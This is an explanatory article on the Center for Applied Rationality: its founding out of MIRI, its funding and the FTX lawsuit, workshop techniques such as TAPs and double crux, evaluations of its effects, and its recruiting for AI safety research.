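# The Center for Applied Rationality: its workshops, its ties to MIRI and its recruiting for AI safety

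## What is the Center for Applied Rationality, and who has run and paid for it?

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) is a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that teaches techniques for thinking and making decisions at residential workshops. Julia Galef, Anna Salamon, Michael "Valentine" Smith and Andrew Critch founded it in 2012. Its standard course, the mainline workshop, lasts about four and a half days. CFAR ran dozens of these up to early 2020, mostly stopped for five years, and started again in November 2025. It now asks people to call it "a" Center for Applied Rationality, because its staff no longer want to claim it is the only one.

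CFAR grew out of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), another Berkeley nonprofit, which works on the risk that advanced AI will cause human extinction. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher and writer, co-founded MIRI in 2000. It was called the Singularity Institute until 2013. Yudkowsky also wrote the Sequences, a long series of essays on how to reason well, and in 2009 started LessWrong, a website where people could discuss them. Its readers became the rationalist community. Many of them moved to the San Francisco Bay Area, and many share MIRI's fears about AI.

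### From MIRI project to separate charity

Salamon joined MIRI in 2008. In *What's going on at CFAR?* (2025), she guesses that perhaps twenty people in the world then worked on AI risk, together doing the work of about five full-time jobs. Jennifer Kahn's 2016 New York Times profile of CFAR, quoted in Rice and Naik's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*, reports that Yudkowsky kept finding that people could not think clearly about the subject or dismissed it. In 2011, according to the profile, Salamon volunteered to work out how to overcome this.

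The staff have also given a simpler account of why CFAR was founded. According to CFAR's *Applied Rationality Workshops*, the founders included "extreme fans" of the Sequences and of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel in which Harry is a young scientist, which Yudkowsky published online in instalments from 2010 to 2015. The novel also served as a recruiting tool, leading readers to LessWrong and from there to the workshops. Both accounts can be true, but helping people think clearly about AI and promoting rationality for its own sake call for different priorities. CFAR had to choose between them in 2016, when it announced a new focus on AI safety.

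The first trials took place in the summer of 2011, before CFAR had a name. Salamon advertised a week-long "mini-camp" for the end of May, and a Rationality Boot Camp ran from mid-June into August. Three more mini-camps followed between May and July 2012. Yudkowsky helped with the material by asking LessWrong readers in March 2012 to invent exercises that would train particular mental skills, and several of them won prizes. SPARC, a free summer programme on mathematics and rationality for high-school students, held its first session in August 2012.

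Rice and Naik trace CFAR's articles of incorporation to July 2011, a little earlier than the usual founding date. The corporation was then called the "Feynman Foundation". People around MIRI called it the "Rationality Group" or "Rationality Org" until the spring of 2012, and it took its present name on 10 July 2012.

### The founders and the directors

Galef was CFAR's president until the end of 2016. She left to run the Update Project, which tried to help influential decision-makers form more accurate views. In 2021 she published *The Scout Mindset*, a popular book about wanting to see things as they are. Salamon counts the book among the results of CFAR's early attempts to make the wider public more rational, an aim it no longer actively pursues.

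Critch, a mathematician, taught in the early years and helped start SPARC. He later founded the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that supports university researchers who study threats to human survival, and did research at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley.

Smith taught at CFAR until 2018, when the organisation announced that he would no longer have any staff or volunteer role. He and Salamon have since worked together at LARC/Bramble, a smaller spin-off. In December 2025, Salamon wrote that CFAR was considering bringing Smith back to the workshop staff.

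Salamon, the founder who stayed, was initially executive director. When Galef left, Salamon became president and Pete Michaud replaced her as executive director. He held the post for a little over a year. In February 2018 he moved to an advisory role and Timothy Telleen-Lawton succeeded him; the same announcement reported that CFAR had acquired a permanent venue. Duncan Sabien, who directed the curriculum for much of his time at CFAR and left in 2019, expected the organisation under Telleen-Lawton to look quite different from the one he had helped to shape. By the end of 2025 Salamon was executive director again. When a LessWrong reader asked who was in charge of the revived organisation, she replied that "the buck stops with me".

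### How big it was

CFAR says it ran about 60 workshops from 2012 to early 2020. *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops* (2025), the post that announced its return, gives the same number but describes them as retreats "of various kinds" lasting four days or more. That is probably the better description, since the 2017 programme, for instance, included a workshop for MIRI researchers and two advanced "Tier II" workshops. Rice and Naik count seven main workshops in 2013, nine in 2014, four in 2015 and eight in 2017, with no figure for 2016.

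Salamon counts about 1,900 guests at programmes of this length, but notes that this includes some people more than once because she added up attendance at many separate events. CFAR's home page lists 1,317 workshop alumni, up from 909 in July 2017. The number of individuals is probably closer to 1,317, although CFAR does not define "alumnus" and may have left out people who attended only its more specialised programmes.

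### Who paid for it

Participants provided part of the money. CFAR charged $3,900 for a workshop throughout this period, so a group of 32, a typical size by 2017, would have brought in about $125,000 if everybody had paid in full. Salamon writes that a significant share of this income came from people in effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the ways to do the most good. They had heard that the workshops would make them better at this, so they balked less at the price.

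The rest came from grants and donations. The largest institutional funder on record is Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that spends mainly the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and the Long-Term Future Fund began funding the center later. SFF distributes money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and the Long-Term Future Fund is one of four EA Funds that pool donations. The sums below are those Rice and Naik list up to 2020.

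| Date | Source | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2015 | Future of Life Institute | $111,757 | A workshop for promising AI students |
| May 2016 | Open Philanthropy | $304,000 | SPARC, over two years |
| July 2016 | Open Philanthropy | $1,035,000 | General support, over two years |
| May 2017 | Open Philanthropy | $340,000 | A European summer programme on rationality |
| January 2018 | Open Philanthropy | $560,000 | SPARC and related activities |
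| January 2018 | Open Philanthropy | $1,000,000 | General support, over two years |
| 2017–18 fundraiser | Individual donors | $759,829 | General support |
| April 2019 | Long-Term Future Fund | $150,000 | To cover a funding shortfall |
| August 2019 | SFF | $110,000 | Grant in SFF's first round |
| November 2019 | SFF | $150,000 | Grant in SFF's next round |
| 2019–20 fundraiser | Individual donors | $225,552 | General support |
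| February 2020 | Open Philanthropy | $375,000 | Exit grant, about a year's support |

Open Philanthropy's six grants total about $3.6 million. A third of that was for the summer programmes for students, and the other $2.4 million was for CFAR's general work. The funder had reservations from the start. In its write-up of the 2016 general grant, it mentioned "some doubts about CFAR's management and operations" and only limited improvement over the previous two years.

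CFAR ran short of money in 2019 because it had held no fundraiser in 2018, in the wake of a scandal over its handling of allegations against a community member. The Long-Term Future Fund's $150,000 grant was meant to carry it through the next few months without major cuts. The fund recommended a second grant in August 2019, then withdrew the recommendation when a private donor provided the money instead.

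Salamon says that a large majority of donations between 2012 and 2020 came from donors worried about AI risk, who gave because CFAR recruited for MIRI and, to a lesser extent, for other AI safety projects, or because they believed it would help with AI risk in some other way. She offers no breakdown, and the table is not enough to check her claim, since about $3 million of the $5.1 million in it was for general support. But there is little reason to doubt her, because she was at CFAR throughout and helped run it, and the admission hurts its image as a neutral school of good thinking.

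### Lightcone and the FTX suit

CFAR has also handled money for Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong and a conference venue in Berkeley, as its fiscal sponsor. A fiscal sponsor is an established charity that takes in donations for a project and is legally responsible for them, while the project's own staff decide what to do. Lightcone's head, Oliver Habryka, was also the main investigator of the Long-Term Future Fund's 2019 grant to CFAR.

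The sponsorship drew CFAR into the bankruptcy of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been a leading donor to EA causes. On 13 May 2024, FTX and four affiliated companies sued CFAR, Lightcone, a Lightcone subsidiary and the FTX Foundation in the Delaware bankruptcy court (PacerMonitor, *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al*, 2024). They wanted money back, partly under the rules on fraudulent transfers, which can apply even if the recipient did nothing wrong. A bankrupt company's estate can reclaim what the company gave away in the two years before it failed if it was insolvent at the time and got too little in return, so charitable gifts are especially open to such claims.

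The disputed transfers dated from March to October 2022. Lightcone said it had received about $4 million in FTX grants and had spent nearly all of it on the work the grants were meant to fund by the time FTX collapsed. It also said it had offered the estate a large part of its remaining assets and cash, and that the estate had refused without naming a figure of its own. In June 2024 the two sides agreed to give CFAR and Lightcone more time to respond to the complaint. CFAR's published budget for 2026 has no item for the dispute.

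### The pause and the return

CFAR announced in June 2020 that it was taking a sabbatical because of the pandemic. It tried a coaching programme that autumn, but no regular workshops followed. Funding and leadership problems also contributed. Open Philanthropy, CFAR's largest institutional backer, had made its exit grant in February, before the lockdowns, and Salamon was losing faith in how she had been running the organisation. CFAR now describes what happened as "narrative bankruptcy".

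During the break, CFAR still ran four workshops in the Czech Republic in the autumn of 2022, all free for participants. Salamon says it could consider this because the funding climate was different when it planned them. CFAR properly returned to running workshops with a pilot in California on 5–9 November 2025, then held a second near Austin, Texas, in January 2026.

The new CFAR is a much smaller operation. Before 2020, full-time staff did most of the teaching and curriculum work, and many of them worked more than 60 hours a week. All the instructors now work very part-time and are paid by the hour. Salamon thinks this is healthier for them, and it also means that hardly anyone's livelihood depends on CFAR staying open if it turns out not to deserve to.

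Money is tight all the same. In December 2025 CFAR had about $129,000 in hand, enough for four months, and wanted another $200,000 or so in donations to get comfortably through 2026. Its costs for the year looked like this:

- The venue, a house in Bodega Bay on the Californian coast, would cost about $285,000, mostly in mortgage payments, upkeep and taxes, and bring in about $200,000 from outside bookings. CFAR puts the net cost at only $20,000 to $50,000, because holding its own events there saves it rent elsewhere.
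- Four workshops would lose about $130,600 between them. The estimate starts from the November pilot, which lost about $28,400, and allows for the cost of hiring a venue in Austin.
- Administration would take about $72,000 and curriculum development about $25,000.

Without the notional saving on rent, that leaves roughly $313,000 for donors and reserves to cover, and the workshops account for the largest share. A workshop with 25 people paying full price would make a profit, so the losses come from empty places and financial aid. Salamon concedes that CFAR has no proven plan for supporting itself now that it no longer raises money by promising to help with AI risk. In an emergency, it could sell the Bodega Bay house and run on the proceeds for a few years. If the new approach cannot cover its costs, she intends to close CFAR rather than return to the old one.

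It has kept going so far, but more slowly than planned. By mid-June 2026, only the Austin workshop had taken place that year. On 16 June, Kingsley and pregreene announced the next one in *Upcoming CFAR Workshop*, for 30 September to 4 October in the San Francisco Bay Area. It probably went ahead, because on 3 December, in a notice with the same title, Kingsley and pregreene (2026) mentioned "other workshops we've been running recently", though they gave no dates. The December notice invites applications for another Bay Area workshop on 23–27 March 2027.

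## What do the workshops teach, and do they work?

A mainline workshop runs from Wednesday evening to Sunday night in a large house, where about 25 guests stay with a dozen staff and volunteers. Guests usually share bedrooms. They eat together, talk late into the evening and take small classes, where they do much of the work in pairs. Early on, everyone writes a list of "bugs", CFAR's word for anything in their lives they want to improve, from an untidy desk to a career they dislike. They then practise each technique on problems from the list.

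In 2025 CFAR replaced its flat $3,900 fee with one based on income, which ranges from $2,000 for people who are under 25 or earn less than $75,000 a year to $5,000 for those who earn more than $170,000. *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops* estimates that $3,900 in 2012 is worth about $5,500 today, so even the top rate is slightly lower than the original fee after inflation. The fee covers food and lodging, and participants who decide two weeks after getting home that the workshop was not worth it can ask for a refund.

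Jennifer Kahn attended a workshop for her profile in the New York Times Magazine, which presented CFAR as a new kind of self-improvement based on "cold, hard rationality". That description fits the bugs list, but it is an odd one for an organisation that wanted to help people think about human extinction. CFAR's staff hoped the same skills would help people both improve themselves and think about extinction.

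### The techniques

Duncan Sabien, the former curriculum director, was the main author of the handbook that explains CFAR's techniques. CFAR at first gave it only to participants, then published it online in January 2020. Many of its ideas come from psychologists, therapists or other groups, and CFAR's contribution was often to turn an idea into an exercise that people could learn in an hour or two.

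Trigger-action plans, or TAPs, are the simplest technique. You pick something you want to do and tie a small action to a specific event that will happen at the right moment, such as "When I come through the front door, I put my keys on the hook." Then you rehearse the plan in your head a few times. The trigger has to be something you can't help noticing, so the feel of the door handle works better than "when I get home". The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer called such plans "implementation intentions", and psychologists had tested them many times before CFAR existed. They probably have the best research behind them of anything in the curriculum.

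The "inner simulator" is CFAR's name for the part of the mind that quickly predicts what will happen, without deliberate reasoning. Its predictions often differ from the opinions people give when asked. In one CFAR example, you may think a potted plant is a good present for your mother, but not see her smile when you imagine her unwrapping it.

Murphyjitsu uses the inner simulator to test plans. Someone who intends to go running three mornings a week, for example, imagines that it is two months later and they have stopped. If this doesn't surprise them, they ask what went wrong. Perhaps it rained for a week and they never started again. They change the plan to deal with that, for instance by joining a gym for wet days, and imagine failure again. They repeat this until failure would shock them. The method is close to the "premortem" of the psychologist Gary Klein, in which a team assumes that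 its project has failed and explains why.

Goal factoring starts from something you already do and asks what you get out of it. *New York* magazine's *58 minutes with Julia Galef* describes it as breaking a goal into smaller pieces, but the main point is to find out whether you could get the same benefits in a better way. Say you spend $60 a week writing in a café:

1. List everything the café gives you: good coffee, quiet, a reason to leave the flat.
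2. Look for a cheaper or better way to get each one. You could buy a coffee machine and write in the library.
3. Imagine that you have made the switch. If you feel a pang, you have probably missed something, such as chatting with the staff, and need to add it to the list.

You may well end up keeping the café, but you will know why.

CFAR got goal factoring from Geoff Anders, the founder of Leverage Research, a nonprofit that worked on psychology and self-improvement. Leverage organised the Effective Altruism Summit in 2013, where CFAR taught a free, shortened workshop to about 50 people. CFAR gave some members of Leverage financial aid to attend its courses, and Leverage recruited several CFAR alumni.

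Hamming questions are named after Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Labs who used to ask colleagues what the most important problems in their field were, and then why they weren't working on them. CFAR asks participants the same questions about their own lives. Someone whose bugs list is full of tips for answering email faster might realise that their main problem is not wanting the job.

Comfort zone expansion, or CoZE, resembles exposure therapy, in which patients gradually face something they fear. You choose something harmless you avoid, try a mild version of it, and notice how you react. A person who never complains in restaurants might ask a waiter to swap a cold dish for a hot one. CFAR later changed "expansion" to "exploration", since you might discover that you had a good reason to avoid the thing.

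Focusing comes from Eugene Gendlin, a philosopher and psychotherapist. You pay attention to a vague physical feeling about a problem, suggest words for it, and check whether they fit. You might notice a tight stomach on Sunday evening and try "I'm nervous about the meeting", which feels slightly off. Then you try "I promised something I can't finish", and the tightness eases. Gendlin believed that the body often registers a problem before a person can describe it. A phrase that brings relief may still be wrong, so it needs checking against the facts.

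CFAR developed double crux for two people who disagree. Each looks for beliefs that their own opinion depends on, and together they try to find one that both opinions depend on but that they disagree about. For example, a couple might disagree about moving to a cheaper flat further from town. She wants to move and he doesn't, but they find that she would give up the idea if the journey to work took more than 45 minutes, and he would agree to it if the journey took less. They can then settle the question by taking the train one weekday morning and timing it. The technique works less well when a view rests on many small reasons, because no single fact would change either person's mind.

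### Keeping score

CFAR also released the Credence Calibration Game, a quiz that trains people to know how sure they should be. Players choose one of two answers and say how confident they are, from 50% to 99%. If *p* is the stated confidence, a right answer scores 100(1 + log₂ *p*) points and a wrong one scores 100(1 + log₂(1 − *p*)). A player who says 90% therefore gains about 85 points if right and loses about 232 if wrong.

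Take a player who feels 90% sure but is right only 70% of the time. The average score per question is 0.7 × 85 − 0.3 × 232, or about −10. The same player with the same knowledge would do much better with more modest claims:

| Stated confidence | Score if right | Score if wrong | Average when right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | +26 | −32 | +9 |
| 70% | +49 | −74 | +12 |
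| 80% | +68 | −132 | +8 |
| 90% | +85 | −232 | −10 |
| 99% | +99 | −564 | −100 |

The average is highest at 70%, the player's true rate. However much players know, the formula gives them the best average score when they state their real chance of being right, and a lower one when they overstate or understate it.

### What has changed since 2025

About two thirds of the new workshop is old material, including the bugs list, TAPs and the inner simulator. CFAR first tried some of the new material in June 2025, at a $500 mini-workshop that was half classic and half experimental, and asked guests to help improve the new classes.

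These cover topics such as pride in craftsmanship, "surprise logs", in which people record when their own reactions surprise them, and where people find the energy for hard or uncertain work. Some draw on other fields. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central planner can have all the knowledge spread across an economy, and CFAR applies this to a single mind, where conscious planning also misses a lot.

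Classes now fill the first two days, and the second half of the workshop is meant to help people fit the techniques into their ordinary lives. On the last day of the November 2025 pilot, guests spent three and a half hours on "Questing", an exercise done in pairs. One person, the hero, worked on anything they liked for about ten minutes while the other, the sidekick, helped as directed, and then they swapped roles. According to *What's going on at CFAR?*, Questing got the best ratings of any activity. Salamon says that similar exercises in the past left many people feeling hurried or attacked.

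### Measuring the results

Participants have always liked the workshops. At the end of 2013, CFAR reported an average score of 9.3 out of 10 for the question "Are you glad you came?" But people can enjoy a retreat and make friends there without becoming more rational.

CFAR ran its only randomised trial of the workshops in 2012. It admitted 15 applicants at random, kept 17 others as a control group, and surveyed both groups before the workshops and about a year later. Income, happiness and exercise showed no visible improvement, but emotional stability improved (p = 0.002), as did general self-efficacy, the belief that you can solve the problems you meet (p = 0.007). A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the workshops had no effect.

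Those are low p-values, but CFAR had measured many outcomes, and some were bound to look good by chance. Dan Keys, CFAR's research associate, warns in *2015 Longitudinal Study* that this also exaggerates the effects that do turn up. He later said it had been a mistake not to write up the trial properly. CFAR had rightly thought it too small to be informative, but people who had spent a year in the control group wanted to know the results.

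The 2015 study was larger and had no control group. Keys surveyed 196 people about a week before they attended workshops between February 2014 and April 2015. About a year later, 135 of them (69%) answered again. Their average age was 27. The table gives some of the changes, expressed in standard deviations, a measure of how much people in the group differed before the workshops. A rise of 0.3 would take an average participant from the 50th percentile of the original group to the 62nd.

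| Measure | Change | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Effective approaches to projects | 0.45 | Yes |
| Emotions help rather than hinder | 0.41 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with work or study | 0.36 | Yes |
| Rate of finding useful techniques | 0.34 | Yes |
| Feeling less stuck in life | 0.31 | Yes |
| Conscientiousness | 0.24 | Yes |
| Happiness | 0.19 | Yes |
| General self-efficacy | 0.16 | Yes |
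| Emotional stability | 0.13 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with social life | 0.11 | No |
| Income | 0.05 | No |
| Useful conversations | 0.02 | No |
| Hours worked | −0.10 | No |

The two positive results from 2012 appeared again, though they were small. Participants also said they now found a useful new technique every 59 days, compared with every 98 days before.

All the improvements were in things people reported about themselves. Such reports have some value, since friends' ratings of how happy someone is tend to agree with the happiness scale that Keys used. But workshops also teach people which answers are good ones. Participants learn that they should plan for obstacles and that emotions can be useful, and afterwards they report planning for obstacles more and getting more help from their emotions. Keys recommends putting less weight on those two results, which come from the measures with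 the two largest effects in the table.

CFAR's best study doesn't show whether its graduates reason better. Keys included tests of three well-known biases, but the participants did not show those biases clearly enough for any improvement to be detectable. A fourth test used this puzzle: Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George isn't. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, whether or not Anne is married, because if she is, she is looking at George, and if she isn't, Jack is looking at her. Before the workshop 34% got it right, and afterwards 43% of a different group did, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

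Keys makes a decent case that missing replies had little effect on the other improvements. For the last two workshops, CFAR followed up with participants until 88% had answered, and the average improvement was the same as in the whole sample. Growing older is also unlikely to explain the improvements, since conscientiousness rises by only about 0.03 a year at this age, and people who answered after 15 months had not improved more than those who answered after six months.

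Regression to the mean is harder to dismiss. People may sign up for a workshop when life is going badly, and their lives would then tend to improve without it. Much of that recovery could happen within six months, so the timing of the replies doesn't rule this out. Keys asked the staff whether participants usually arrived at a high or low point. Five people replied, and their average was 0.4 on a scale from −10 to 10, slightly towards a high point. This is weak evidence, as the staff themselves stressed. A control group would have settled the matter, but Keys thought it too expensive to find people who wanted to attend and then keep them away for a year.

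*My experience of the 2025 CFAR Workshop*, a participant's account, compares the gain in work satisfaction with the effect of antidepressants, which it puts at about 0.3. The antidepressant figure is the benefit over a placebo, but CFAR had no control group, so its figure also includes any placebo effect and the effects of everything else that happened to participants over the year.

For its 2017 impact report, CFAR staff read alumni's answers to a May 2016 survey and counted those who met three conditions: their current path was high-impact, it was substantially better than their previous one, and CFAR had played a significant part in the change. They judged that 18% of the workshop participants surveyed met all three. *No standard metric for CFAR workshops?*, a post on LessWrong, objects that this method relies on people's accounts of their own past and that nobody can compare the result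 with other programmes. A more basic problem is that CFAR both decided what counted as high-impact and judged which alumni qualified.

Keys replied that CFAR still collected the standard measures but found them of little use for improving classes. Results took months to arrive and were too noisy to show whether one workshop was better than the last. CFAR also could not use them to separate the effect of a single class, such as TAPs, from that of the rest of the week. This is a reasonable defence, but it means CFAR had to decide what to teach on some other basis.

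### The argument over progress

On 20 December 2019, CFAR's staff took questions from LessWrong readers in an "ask me anything" thread, *We run the Center for Applied Rationality, AMA*. Salamon's favorite question came from Ben Pace, who worked on the LessWrong website. Pace had found CFAR's events useful, but he thought that at least a quarter of recent attendees had probably not read the Sequences, and he expected that many would spend years examining their own minds without adding to the community's knowledge.

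Pace compared CFAR to a private company whose discoveries stay with its staff instead of entering the public record, as they would in science. He was particularly worried about Michael "Valentine" Smith, who had written that he had experienced enlightenment and who seemed puzzled when Oliver Habryka asked for evidence that other people could check. Pace pointed out that MIRI had also been obscure for years, but had eventually published explanations of its research that he could follow.

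Salamon replied that many participants had not read the Sequences even at the first paid workshops, and that this was partly deliberate, because CFAR wanted to reach more kinds of people. She agreed that CFAR should do more to encourage explicit, checkable reasoning, but said that producing knowledge was not its main job. It also hoped to educate people who would produce knowledge, and she said that a good number of AI safety researchers gave CFAR some credit for the way they worked.

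Adam Scholl, another staff member, described it as the difference between doing science and helping to create scientists. He used this to explain CFAR's interest in circling, a group conversation practice in which people describe what they notice and feel about each other in the moment. He said promising researchers often seemed bad at imagining what other people were feeling, so CFAR sought out specialists in that skill. He admitted that CFAR had also employed a few people who seemed to like circling for its own sake and sometimes talked about it in ways he found unhealthy.

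Pace found this helpful but not enough, because he still could not tell from the outside which of CFAR's discoveries were true. The handbook came out a few weeks later and partly addressed his complaint. It lets anyone read how the techniques are supposed to work, but it isn't evidence that they do.

By 2022 Salamon had become a sharper critic than Pace. In *Comment reply*, Salamon (2022) argues that CFAR made less progress towards a "real art of rationality" than people might have hoped. CFAR kept a class if the staff found it convincing, students liked it and seemed changed by it, and the staff liked the changes. It gave too little weight to whether classes helped anyone make lasting progress on a problem in the outside world.

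She thinks the pressures behind this are hard to resist. Testing a technique on real work is slow and may produce an embarrassing result. An instructor who skips the test can produce more classes, and they may well be more popular. Guests' own goals also helped less than she had expected, because people often judge success at work or in public speaking by the impression they make on others. That is harder to do in mathematics or programming. AI safety might have provided a serious outside test, but finding out whether anything had helped took far too long, while CFAR could see at once whether a class was drawing people into the field.

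Salamon calls all this "personal guesswork", and she may be too harsh. In the same post she says the old workshops gave many people real value, both directly and through the friends and collaborators they met. Some programmes for MIRI researchers did get the kind of test she wanted. For example, a version of Focusing for research was included partly because it had helped with actual research. When CFAR announced its return in 2025, Scholl and another former instructor, Lauren Lee, publicly welcomed it, though Sabien strongly advised people not to go.

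Still, her account fits the measurements fairly well. If CFAR kept the classes that left people feeling more capable, we would expect its alumni to report feeling more capable, and they did. Showing that they had also become better at solving hard problems would take a different kind of study, and CFAR has not published one. The new CFAR has not solved this problem, and in 2025 it asked LessWrong readers what data it should collect and how to give guests more contact with reality during a workshop. Salamon's model for this was the Burning Man festival, where people experimenting with their minds may also have to repair an electronic sculpture after a windstorm, and can see whether it lights up.

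## How did CFAR bring people into AI safety?

CFAR brought people into AI safety in two main ways. Its mainline workshops taught general thinking skills and introduced participants to a community where many people worried about AI. From 2015 it also ran specialised programmes, some with MIRI, for people who might work on AI safety themselves.

For most of this time the mainline workshops had no official AI content. Salamon has written that CFAR was more open about its interest in AI in some years than in others. The 2012 mini-camps, which still belonged to MIRI, included a class or two on AI safety. CFAR then dropped the subject from the timetable, though it remained a large part of why Salamon worked there. She doesn't think the same was true of Galef and some of the others.

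Her motive still shaped the workshops. It made her want to keep control of the organisation and influenced which applicants she wanted to admit. She also pushed for classes on Bayes' theorem, a rule for how far new evidence should change a belief, because she thought people needed it to follow the argument about AI risk. One LessWrong reader later disputed this, saying that a short story had convinced them when they knew nothing about Bayes' theorem. The reader suspected that CFAR would do better to look for people who already take strange arguments seriously than to try to produce them.

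CFAR was, to some extent, already looking for people who could help with AI safety. Salamon writes in *What's going on at CFAR?* that she was "scared about AI risk, all the time", and that at workshops she paid most attention to guests who were good at mathematics or programming and thought in ways MIRI would recognise. She also noticed people who might donate, organise alumni or spread the group's ideas. She was too tired to take much interest in others, such as someone who could make things that nobody at CFAR could.

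Leah, who taught at CFAR for a year, remembers that some colleagues worked there because they saw it as their best chance to reduce the risk of human extinction. That wasn't her reason. She told people she taught "defensive driving for your brain". So two instructors at the same workshop could define success quite differently, and guests had no easy way to tell.

### The 2016 announcement

On 3 December 2016 CFAR made its AI safety motive official. In *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety*, Salamon (2016) argued that a shortage of supporters was a smaller problem for the field than the fact that people could not yet think well enough about the subject, alone or together. Making AI safe was an unsolved research problem, so persuading thousands of people to repeat MIRI's current opinions would achieve little. It would be more useful to help a small number of people get better at finding out what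 was true.

She had three groups in mind: students, researchers and managers in AI who already cared about safety; effective altruists choosing careers; and enthusiasts who wanted to understand how good thinking works, even on a question as confusing as this one.

Salamon called the strategy "Brier boosting", as opposed to "signal boosting", or spreading a message. A Brier score is the squared gap between a forecast's stated probability and the result. Lower scores are better, so a commenter pointed out that "Brier boosting" literally means making forecasts worse. The designer of CFAR's calibration game also disliked the name, but supported the change in strategy "whole-heartedly".

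The practical changes were less clear. Salamon told a worried reader that the ordinary workshops would continue and get about as much development time as before. CFAR valued having a varied community around it and needed the fees. The following week, it posted a longer statement on its website. A reader of *CFAR's new mission statement (on our website)* warned that the jargon would put off some of the people CFAR hoped to attract.

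In *The Center for Applied Rationality has historically had a "cause-neutral" mission*, Stephanie Zolayvar (2016) described the change as a partial move towards AI safety. Salamon answered that she wanted a "wrong question button". She suggested that CFAR should be about "Rationality for its own sake, for the sake of existential ...", and asked for help saying this more clearly. There is a reasonable idea in this seemingly contradictory phrase. If you study thinking only to reach a conclusion you already hold, you will probably study it badly, and then you won't be much use on a hard research problem.

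### Should a rationality group be neutral?

Many of CFAR's friends thought it should not favour any cause. Some cared a great deal about AI safety and believed that a neutral CFAR would serve it better, because it could attract people whom an open focus on AI would scare off. One commenter on *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety* had enjoyed a workshop that May, and wrote that they had been willing to come partly because CFAR seemed separate from MIRI, whose work on AI they doubted. Another proposed two organisations, one for rationality in general and one for AI, much as Open Philanthropy had split off from the charity evaluator GiveWell.

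The most developed objection came from a lawyer who worked on homelessness and had attended one of the first mini-camps in 2011. In a comment under *Further discussion of CFAR's focus on AI safety*, the lawyer predicted that staff who worked and socialised almost entirely with people worried about AI would be tempted to teach only the methods that led others to the same worry. They might not notice they were doing this, because work on AI risk gives so little feedback. Somebody who works on nuclear weapons for ten years can count the warheads, but a group that is failing to reduce AI risk may look much like one that is succeeding. And if CFAR trained the leading experts itself, few of them might be willing to say that CFAR had failed.

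The lawyer accepted special seminars for AI researchers but objected to making them the purpose of the whole organisation. The lawyer thought this might even increase the risk from AI by cutting CFAR off from people with other ways of thinking.

A reader who disagreed replied that an open commitment has advantages that counting seminars would miss. People who know that everyone else in the room is serious about AI safety can rely on each other when they make plans. This is harder if the organisation that brought them together claims to have no favourite cause.

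Salamon had answered the general complaint in her 12 December post, the one the lawyer was commenting on. She said CFAR was too small to give every cause equal attention but could still be fair to the people it taught. It would give them all the information they would want, including any that CFAR thought misleading, and introduce them to good thinkers of any opinion. She also said it would do nothing that would work less well if guests knew the reasoning behind it.

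She also said that Smith and Galef had joined in 2012 intending to build a neutral organisation, and admitted that she had handled this badly. She blamed poor planning and denied being devious. Her account suggests that people inside CFAR, as well as outsiders, had been unsure what it was for.

### Courses for future researchers

By then CFAR had been running AI programmes for over a year. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with AI and other large-scale risks, paid for a workshop for promising AI students in 2015. CFAR also helped MIRI with the MIRI Summer Fellows Program (MSFP), a longer course for people who might become safety researchers, and ran a Workshop on AI Safety Strategy. The AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS) workshops followed in February 2018. CFAR and MIRI ran them together until 2020, and MIRI used them partly to find staff.

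The summer camps for teenagers, SPARC and its European counterpart ESPR, were a less direct route into AI safety. Their students were years away from choosing a career, so the camps could do little to meet MIRI's immediate need for researchers.

Salamon says in *Comment reply* that work on AI in the programmes for MIRI researchers sometimes gave the staff new ideas about how to reason. Edward Kmett, a programmer, had been stuck on a problem for a while when he took the class on Focusing for research, and the class helped him make a small breakthrough. This is only one case, but it is the kind of result CFAR had hoped for in 2016.

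Cases like this were rare, and CFAR got much more feedback from recruiting. By the end of the week, staff could see whether a guest was talking about a career in AI safety or seemed more likely to defer to MIRI.

### Internal double crux

Salamon's main example of how this affected the teaching is internal double crux, an exercise she developed herself. It is a version of double crux, an exercise for two people who disagree, in which the conversation is between two parts of one person's mind.

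Salamon took many people through a 90-minute version about AI risk. It was meant for someone who found the arguments convincing on paper but didn't really expect anything to happen, or the reverse. The exercise went roughly like this:

1. You ask yourself whether the risk is real, and whether words such as "AI" refer to anything definite.
2. You let your gut expectations answer. What do you actually expect to see happen?
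3. You let your more abstract knowledge reply, and go back and forth, with each side trying to learn what the other knows.
4. You stop when you reach a view that all of you can accept.

The idea came partly from how mathematicians read textbooks. They may check a proof line by line, agree that it is correct, and still not see why the theorem has to be true, so they keep questioning themselves until it seems obvious. Salamon hoped that people would do the same with AI risk and end up with more accurate beliefs, whatever those turned out to be.

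She gave the exercise a prominent place at AIRCS and MSFP, and says in *Comment reply* that a significant reason was that it often persuaded people to take AI risk seriously. That would be fine if it persuaded people only of true things, but she now thinks it often helped the more verbal part of the mind overpower the other part, even when the verbal part was wrong.

One participant, whom she calls "Bob", had burnt out badly while working on AI safety. She did an internal double crux with him, and afterwards he happily told her he was no longer very worried about it. He went back to working directly on AI safety, and a year or so later he burnt out badly again. The exercise had helped him ignore a fear that contained useful information.

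Salamon says she has several similar stories about other people and other inner conflicts. She concludes that the technique often helped people convince themselves of things they already had some other reason to want to believe. These are cases she remembers, without a count of the people who did the exercise and were fine, so they don't show how often it went wrong. CFAR could have run a fairly simple test by asking people to use the exercise on a range of claims, some of them false, and seeing whether it moved them towards the truth or just towards the side with the better arguments. Without such a test, the number of people it persuaded was no evidence that it improved their thinking.

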